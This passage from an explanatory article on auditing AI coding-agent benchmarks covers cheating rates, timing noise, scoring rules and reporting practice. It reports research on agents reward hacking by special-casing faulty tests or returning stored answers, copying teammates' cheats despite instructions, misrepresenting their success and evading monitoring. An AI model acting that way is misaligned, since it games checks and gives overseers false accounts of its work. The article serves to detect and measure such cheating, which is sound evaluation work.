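Other evidence suggests that the task matters as much as the model. In METR's tests, o3 cheated far more often on one kernel task than on the tasks as a whole. Cheating rates for the thirteen models tested on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* ranged from 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 13.9%, for a DeepSeek model. Which models cheat most can also change from one test to another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, while several OpenAI models often did. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates'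 code far more often than GPT-5.5.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on 8,600 real coding sessions studied by Transluce, a research organisation. About 2% contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success, and about 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring. These rates from everyday use can serve as a rough comparison, so 2% is a reasonable figure for an illustration. But in most of these sessions the agent had no score to raise, so they are weak evidence about a benchmark that rewards speed.

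The best source for the rate is a random sample from the benchmark itself, with a separate estimate for each agent. If that takes too much work, the auditor can repeat the calculation with a low and a high rate and see whether the conclusion changes.

### When one run affects another

All these bounds assume that runs are independent, meaning that cheating in one run does not make cheating in another more likely. Vaid's experiments show how badly this assumption can fail when agents share a record of one another's work. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty visible test, which a correct program could not pass. Agents were instructed not to write special code for the test and to report any task they could not complete, so an agent that passed the faulty test had cheated.

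Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with code that passed the visible tests marked as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of this gap could arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, which makes agents working on them more likely both to see a cheat and to write one. Vaid therefore also planted records and changed one feature at a time. For one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, so seeing the cheat had a large effect of its own.

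In one experiment, rejecting a cheat didn't stop agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed visible in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it also cheated. An audit that marks a result as invalid may therefore not protect later runs if it leaves the program where later agents can read it.

Cheating also spread when nothing was labelled as accepted. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, in networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. An auditor who sampled only the early runs would have underestimated the later rate.

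This changes what 60 clean runs can rule out. Suppose they come from 15 teams of four, and that either everyone in a team cheats or no one does. The auditor has then made only 15 independent observations, and the upper bound on the cheating rate is 18%, not 5%. For cases in between, statisticians calculate an effective sample size:

effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the number in each group, and ρ measures how alike the runs in a group are, from 0 (no more alike than runs from different groups) to 1 (identical). With 60 runs in groups of four and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of runs is 24, and the bound is about 12%. Reading one run from each of 60 teams would take the same amount of work and bring the bound back to 5%.

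Dependence between runs can also help an auditor, because once one cheat turns up, the best place to look next is the runs whose agents could see it. The judge's flags are right 29% of the time if 2% of runs contain cheating, but 94% of the time if 44% do, as among agents with a cheating neighbour.

Vaid's cheating rates are probably much higher than a runtime benchmark would produce, because an honest agent could not pass the faulty test but can earn a score on a runtime benchmark by optimising the code. The effect also depended heavily on the problem. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem that Vaid used in the networks. Most of the experiments used one small set of problems and one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

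Many benchmarks give every run a fresh copy of the environment, and the experiments suggest that this largely keeps cheating from carrying over between runs. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An auditor should therefore check whether runs shared a conversation, a folder or a record of earlier submissions before counting them as independent evidence.

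## How the two checks change a comparison of runtimes

After both checks, the tester can correct the recorded times in the invented comparison. All 20 of B's programs took 1.2 seconds. Sixteen of A's took 1.0 second, one took 0.02 seconds, and three took 6, 7 and 9 seconds.

Suppose an auditor reads the code and transcripts of all 40 programs and finds one cheat: A's 0.02-second program returns a stored answer. Removing it raises A's mean from 1.90 to 2.00 seconds, because the cheat was A's fastest result. The tester then replaces A's three slow times with their median times from the idle machine, which were 1.0, 1.1 and 8.8 seconds. A's 19 remaining programs now take 26.9 seconds in total, for a mean of 1.42 seconds, compared with 1.20 seconds for B.

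It is too early to report that B is faster, because the tester has corrected only A's times. If the same error affected all twenty of B's times, there would have been no outlier to rerun.

Suppose the harness had run B's programs under a tighter CPU quota than A's. The first rerun kept every program's original settings, including the quota, so B's five controls took 1.2 seconds again and didn't reveal the difference. The tester now lifts the quota for both agents and times all 39 programs in one session on the idle machine. A's sixteen ordinary programs take 0.95 seconds each, and all of B's take 0.96. A's other three again take 1.0, 1.1 and 8.8 seconds, because each uses a single thread and never reached its quota. The means are now 1.37 seconds for A and 0.96 for B.

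| Stage | A's mean | A's median | A's geometric mean | B (all three averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1.90 s | 1.00 s | 1.11 s | 1.20 s |
| Cheat removed | 2.00 s | 1.00 s | 1.37 s | 1.20 s |
| A's slow results corrected | 1.42 s | 1.00 s | 1.13 s | 1.20 s |
| Every program retimed | 1.37 s | 0.95 s | 1.08 s | 0.96 s |
| The same, without A's 8.8-second program | 0.96 s | 0.95 s | 0.96 s | 0.96 s |

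B has the lower mean in every row except the last, but the reason changes. Before the full retiming, A's ordinary programs seemed to take 17% less time than B's, but A's slow results outweighed this advantage. After the retiming, the ordinary programs differ by only 1%, which memory layout alone could explain, and the whole gap between the means comes from A's 8.8-second program. The last row is useful only for locating the gap, because A wrote that program and the tester can't drop it from A's result.

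Correcting only one agent's outliers can even make that agent look faster when the two are equally fast. If A had never written the 8.8-second program, the same partial correction would have given A a mean of 1.01 seconds and B a mean of 1.20, although both have a mean of 0.96 after the full retiming. Rerunning slow results nearly always lowers an agent's mean, partly because of regression to the mean, so the agent with more slow outliers gets more corrections in its favour.

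If retiming every program is impractical, the tester can retime a random sample of each agent's programs under identical settings. In this example, A's ordinary times would have fallen by 5% and B's by 20%, a large enough difference to show that the recorded times weren't comparable.

### What each average reports

The mean suits someone who will run all the programs, or one chosen at random. After the full retiming, the 8.8-second program accounts for a third of A's total running time, and its slowness would matter to a user who had to run it.

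The median describes a typical program and hardly changes from row to row in the table, but it doesn't show that one of A's 19 programs is nine times slower than the others.

The geometric mean of *n* times is the *n*th root of their product. A program that takes twice as long as usual cancels out one that takes half as long, which makes this mean popular for speedups, but a false time near zero can distort it as badly as a false long one. In the table, A has the lower geometric mean as recorded, B after the cheat is removed, A after the slow results are corrected, and B after the full retiming.

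Shetty and colleagues rejected the geometric mean for combining test speedups within a GSO task and use the harmonic mean instead. If a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the geometric mean of the speedups is 10×, but the harmonic mean is 0.2×. If each test originally took one second, the pair now takes about 10 seconds instead of 2, so together they run at a fifth of their former speed.

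If every test originally took the same amount of time, the harmonic mean of speedups is therefore equivalent to comparing total runtimes. A cheat's enormous speedup has little effect on this mean, but one very slow result can dominate it.

### Whether the reference patch stays faster

Benchmarks that compare agents with human experts also depend on the timings of the reference patches. Chen and colleagues tested these timings for GSO, SWE-fficiency and *SWE-Perf* (2025), whose tasks also come from real software projects. They timed all 740 reference patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, two with Intel processors and two with AMD, released between 2019 and 2025. Each machine had 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. They replayed each patch three times on each type of machine, for a total of twelve replays.

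They then applied the rule each benchmark had used to admit its tasks. GSO requires a speedup of at least 1.2× on each selected test, or 1.1× in some cases. SWE-Perf runs each version 20 times, removes outlier runtimes and requires a gain above 5% that a statistical test supports. SWE-fficiency requires the mean improvement to exceed twice the standard deviation of the patched program's times.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
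|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Reference patch faster than the original in all twelve replays | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Original rule satisfied in all twelve replays | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in runtime | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median standard deviation across replays | 3.81 points | 1.41 points | 2.41 points |

SWE-Perf did worst although its timings varied least. Its noise was about 43 times its median signal, compared with 0.07 times for GSO and 0.04 times for SWE-fficiency. In 101 of the 138 SWE-Perf tasks that ran, the median change was within five percentage points of zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the workloads are the cause, since SWE-Perf times a project's existing unit tests, which may barely run the optimised code. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because SWE-Perf's figure already discounts gains that its statistical test doesn't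 support. Even so, only 48 of its reference patches beat the original program every time.

GSO's 39 needs a different explanation, because its typical signal is large. The rule requires success in all twelve replays, and a task with a 95% chance of passing each replay independently would pass all twelve only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues accept that their rule may undercount usable tasks. Shetty and colleagues report that GSO's scores stay fairly consistent across machines if each task has enough resources, because the agent's patch and the expert's run on the same hardware. Both findings can be true because both patches' speedups can fall from 1.25× to 1.15× without changing how they compare. The task would then fail GSO's admission rule but still rank the agent correctly. SWE-Perf's improvements are near zero, so they leave no such margin for timing errors.

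### How the scoring rule changes the order

Two benchmarks can rank agents differently even when all the times are correct. Eight agents had public results on both GSO and SWE-fficiency by the end of April 2026. Chen and colleagues found that the two leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 possible pairs of agents differently. GPT-5 was seventh of the eight on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

GSO gives one point for each task on which the agent reaches the 95% pass mark, and nothing otherwise. No single result can move the score by more than about one percentage point. But a program at 94% scores the same as one that crashes, so timing noise matters a lot near the mark and hardly at all elsewhere.

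*SWE-fficiency* puts a floor of 0.001 under each task's ratio of the agent's speedup to the expert's, written SR, before taking the harmonic mean over the *N* tasks:

score = *N* / Σ (1 / max(SR, 0.001))

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum. Doing twice as well as the expert adds 0.5, and no result, however good, can lower the sum by more than 1 compared with matching the expert. Doing half as well adds 2, and a result at the floor of 0.001 adds 1,000, more than twice the total from 498 tasks on which the agent matches the expert. Chen and colleagues calculated that the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in each agent's score.

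Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first of the eight with a score of 0.225, and its submission was the one in which a single task had a third of the weight. Its SR on that task was 0.00134. By the formula above, leaving the task out would raise the score to about 0.34.

To test how much these extremes matter, Chen and colleagues raised the floor to 0.5, so that the worst possible result added only 2. Six of the eight agents changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs changed order. Opus 4.5 fell to third, and Opus 4.6 rose from third to first. They don't claim that 0.5 is the right floor, and a user who mainly wants to avoid very bad results may well prefer the original. They also scored the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule, which reduced the disagreements between the leaderboards from 9 to 6, so the scoring rule explains some of the mismatch. The different tasks presumably explain much of the rest.

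Comparing agents with experts can itself change how the agents rank. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven combinations of model and coding tool on optimisation tasks from scientific Python projects. The combination with the largest overall speedup, 1.10×, came fourth when the paper compared each result with the expert's. The combination that came first in that comparison had an overall speedup of 1.05×. Large gains on easy tasks had raised the raw averages, but experts had usually made large gains on those tasks too.

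These rankings may also become less informative as agents improve. Chen and colleagues took the best result from ten public submissions for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that passed every replay. These results beat the original program on 449 tasks and matched or beat the expert on 384. On the 66 tasks where they fell short of the expert, the best patch typically reached 85% to 88% of the expert's speedup. Further progress towards the pass mark will therefore show up on few tasks, where a handful of cheats or bad timings could decide how agents rank.

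### Requiring a difference larger than the noise

Ignoring runtime differences that are too small to trust can keep noise out of a ranking. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for a trustworthy difference separately for each workload. Its 102 tasks come from three Python data libraries, and each task has several workloads, such as small and large inputs. Each workload is timed in several fresh containers. Within each container, measurement continues until the 90% confidence interval for the mean is narrow enough or a limit is reached.

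This gives them four estimates of uncertainty, since both the original and the new program vary within a container and between containers. They accept a change only if it is at least twice the largest of the four:

|percentage change| / largest relative interval width ≥ 2

For example, if the four widths are 2%, 2%, 3% and 4%, a program has to become at least 8% faster for the speedup to count. Measuring between containers matters because memory layout can differ from one fresh container to the next.

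By this standard, the experts' patches changed the runtime detectably in 93.1% of tasks. Three agents' patches did so in only 14.7% to 17.6%, although 84.3% to 94.1% of those patches passed the correctness tests. The models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the strongest, so the gap is weak evidence about today's agents. The results still show that many correct patches had no detectable effect on speed. If a benchmark had counted any recorded time below the original as a success, many of these patches would probably have passed.

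Sarıkayak and colleagues label such results "no signal". A real improvement of 5% would get this label if the threshold were 8%, so the label doesn't mean that the programs are equally fast. Budanaz and colleagues address this with a separate test for equivalence. They call two set-ups equivalent in speed only if the data rule out a difference of more than 1.2×, and call the result inconclusive if the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

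Averaging only the detectable changes can also distort a comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent, had an average improvement of 25.29× on tasks with a detectable change, compared with 15.48× for the experts. But the agent's average covers about 15 tasks and a few of them dominate it, while the experts' average covers about 95. If tasks without a detectable change count as 1×, the averages over all 102 tasks are about 4.6× for the agent and 14.5× for the experts.

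### The same program again, or a new program

Timing a program again shows how fast that program is, but not what the agent would write next time. The only evidence that A is more likely than B to write slow programs is one slow program out of 39. If the two agents were equally likely to write slow programs, there would still be a 49% chance (19/39) that the one slow program was A's.

*SWE-fficiency* reports that its score varies by less than 0.5% when the harness times the same patches again, and it concludes that differences in rank reflect real differences in capability rather than measurement noise. But each agent attempted each task only once. The repeated timings are good evidence that the harness is precise, but they don't measure how much the score would change if the agents wrote new patches.

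Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured that second kind of variation. They gave 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified to three models, each with two coding tools and two settings for the randomness of its output. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 transcripts. The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and someone who ran the benchmark only once could have reported any of those ten scores.

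The variation remained when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was set to zero. Small differences in how the computers carry out and group calculations can still change a word, which then affects everything after it. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then planned to search for a particular piece of code in one run and to look through the project in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and eventually put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole folder and fixed the bug.

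The number of runs needed to detect a difference follows from the standard deviation of the scores, σ, and the size of the difference, *d*. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual approximation is:

runs per agent ≈ 16σ² / *d*²

The median standard deviation in the experiment was 1.5 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points therefore takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. Stronger models may need fewer runs, because a task that an agent solves every time adds no variation.

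Scores for speed can vary much more than scores for fixing bugs, because a successful run can produce anything from a slight improvement to a hundredfold one. Budanaz and colleagues estimate that comparing two set-ups with one run on each of 40 kernels can reliably detect only speed differences of about 1.3× to 2.0× or more. A tester on a fixed budget therefore has to choose between timing programs more often and having the agent write more of them. If an agent writes *n* programs and the harness times each one *k* times, the variance of the mean is roughly:

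σ²(agent) / *n* + σ²(timing) / (*n* × *k*)

Suppose the standard deviation is 30% between programs and 3% between repeated timings of one program. Timing five programs once each gives a standard error of 13.5%. Timing each of them ten times reduces it only to 13.4%, whereas timing ten programs once each reduces it to 9.5%. The formula assumes that timing errors are independent, so timing more programs wouldn't have corrected for the quota that slowed all of B's programs.

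### Runs without a valid time

Some runs produce no valid runtime to average because the program crashes, fails the output check, exceeds a time limit or turns out to be a cheat. The benchmark can leave these runs out, count them as failures or give them a substitute value.

The choice of how to score timeouts could have reversed the invented comparison. Suppose the harness had stopped every program after 5 seconds, and the auditor had already removed A's cheated result. A would then have sixteen times of 1.0 second and three timeouts. If the tester leaves out the timeouts, A's mean is 1.00 second and B's is 1.20, so A wins. If the tester records each timeout as 5 seconds, A's mean rises to 1.63 and B wins. If the tester counts timeouts as failures, A completes 16 of 19 programs and B completes all 20.

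A timeout shows that the program needed more than 5 seconds, so statisticians call it a censored value rather than a missing one. A's true recorded mean must therefore be above 1.63 seconds, by an unknown amount. The median is still 1.0 second, since fewer than half the programs timed out. Timeouts are also well worth rerunning with a longer limit, which here would show that two of the three programs need only about a second.

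Leaving crashes and incorrect programs out of a comparison favours agents that fail on hard tasks. Budanaz and colleagues give an unsolved task no speedup score, so they report the success rate separately and compare speeds only on tasks that both set-ups solved. They also report how many tasks each set-up solved that the other did not. Using only shared tasks makes the speed comparison fair, but it can leave out the tasks on which the agents differ most.

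Sehgal and colleagues instead give an incorrect patch a speedup of 1, as if the user had discarded it and kept the original program. *SWE-fficiency* does the same but then divides by the expert's speedup. If the expert made the program 2 times faster, an incorrect patch scores 0.5. If the expert made it 500 times faster, an incorrect patch scores 0.002 and has 250 times as much weight in the harmonic mean. An incorrect patch can also score higher than a correct one. When the expert's speedup is 2, a correct patch that doubles the runtime scores 0.25, half the score of an incorrect patch.

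How to treat cheats depends on the purpose of the comparison. An estimate of how fast an agent's honest programs run should exclude them, but excluding them from a ranking of agents can reward cheating. Suppose an honest agent achieves a 3× speedup on five easy tasks and 1.1× on five hard ones, for a mean of 2.05×. Another agent does equally well on the easy tasks and cheats on the hard ones. Its mean is 3× if the cheats are excluded. If they count as no improvement (1×), its mean is 2×, just below the honest agent's.

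GSO now applies such a penalty, based on the HackDetector judge. Shetty and Jain have GPT-5 assess each patch several times and take a majority vote. Many hacks that pass the correctness tests already fail the speed requirement, because crude tricks often fall short of 95% of the expert's speedup. To account for the rest, GSO's leaderboard shows a "Hack-Adjusted" score beside the ordinary one. The adjustment moved o3 from second place to sixth.

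Showing both scores is sensible because the judge can be wrong, and a false accusation takes a success away from an honest agent. The tester should rerun a program that crashed because another job used up the server's memory, but count the crash as a failure if the program itself used too much. The tester should set this rule in advance too.

Readers can rarely find out which rule a benchmark used. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular software repositories for training and evaluating AI models and agents. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. The audit has 51 entries because one repository handled failures in two ways. In 31 entries, the software dropped failures without any visible count. In 11 it absorbed them into the score, and in 9 it logged them elsewhere. The audit covers only the software's default behavior,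 so researchers who used the software may still have counted the failures themselves.

Masters and colleagues also show how much an unstated rule can matter. Two coding tools, SWE-agent and Agentless, attempted the same 500 tasks with the same model, GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 tasks and Agentless for 4. Agentless led by 15.6 percentage points if missing patches counted as failures, and by 13.3 points if they were excluded. On another benchmark, changing how the software graded saved transcripts reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores on simple question-and-answer and coding tests changed by a point or less, so the problem seems greater for complicated tasks with more ways to fail.

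### What a report of the checks should state

A reader needs enough information to repeat the comparison and to disagree with it. The report should start with the number of runs by each agent and say what happened to every one of them, including those without a valid time. For the invented comparison, this takes a short table:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs submitted | 20 | 20 |
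| Crashed, failed the output check or timed out | 0 | 0 |
| Code and transcripts read | 20 | 20 |
| Removed for cheating | 1 | 0 |
| Slow results rerun | 3 | 0 |
| Slowness vanished / repeated | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Controls rerun in the same session | 5 | 5 |
| Mean, as recorded and after full retiming | 1.90 s, 1.37 s | 1.20 s, 0.96 s |
| Median, as recorded and after full retiming | 1.00 s, 0.95 s | 1.20 s, 0.96 s |

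The report should give the audit's definition of cheating, the rules the agents received, and how the auditor chose which runs to read. If an AI model read the runs, the report should also give the model's instructions and measured error rates. Each removed result should come with the relevant code or command, so that readers can judge whether it was a cheat or an unusual optimisation.

A report should describe the machine, the resource limits and the number of repetitions behind its timings. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) used a dedicated host with no other load, fixed the processor and memory limits, and reported the mean of three measurements. The benchmark also timed the original and reference programs three times each before any agent ran, then froze those values. Freezing them gives every agent the same target, but if the host's speed changes,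 every later score will be off. A report that uses frozen values should therefore give the dates of both the frozen timings and the agents' timings.

The report should also state the rules for choosing slow results and for deciding whether the slowness repeated, and when the tester set these rules. If the tester changed a setting after the first rerun, as with the CPU quota here, the report should give the results under both settings.

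A report that gives a headline average should also give its formula, explain how missing times were treated, and include a measure of uncertainty. That measure should cover new runs by the agent as well as repeated timings. If it covers only the timings, the report should say so. Chen and colleagues recommend showing how much weight each task carries and identifying the tasks whose reference patches held up on different machines. Similarly, a report comparing A and B should say that one program accounts for the entire difference between the means.

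Finally, the report should include every individual time, including those the tester removed or replaced. A reader who wants to count A's cheat as a failure, or who cares only about the typical program, can then recalculate the result without rerunning anything.
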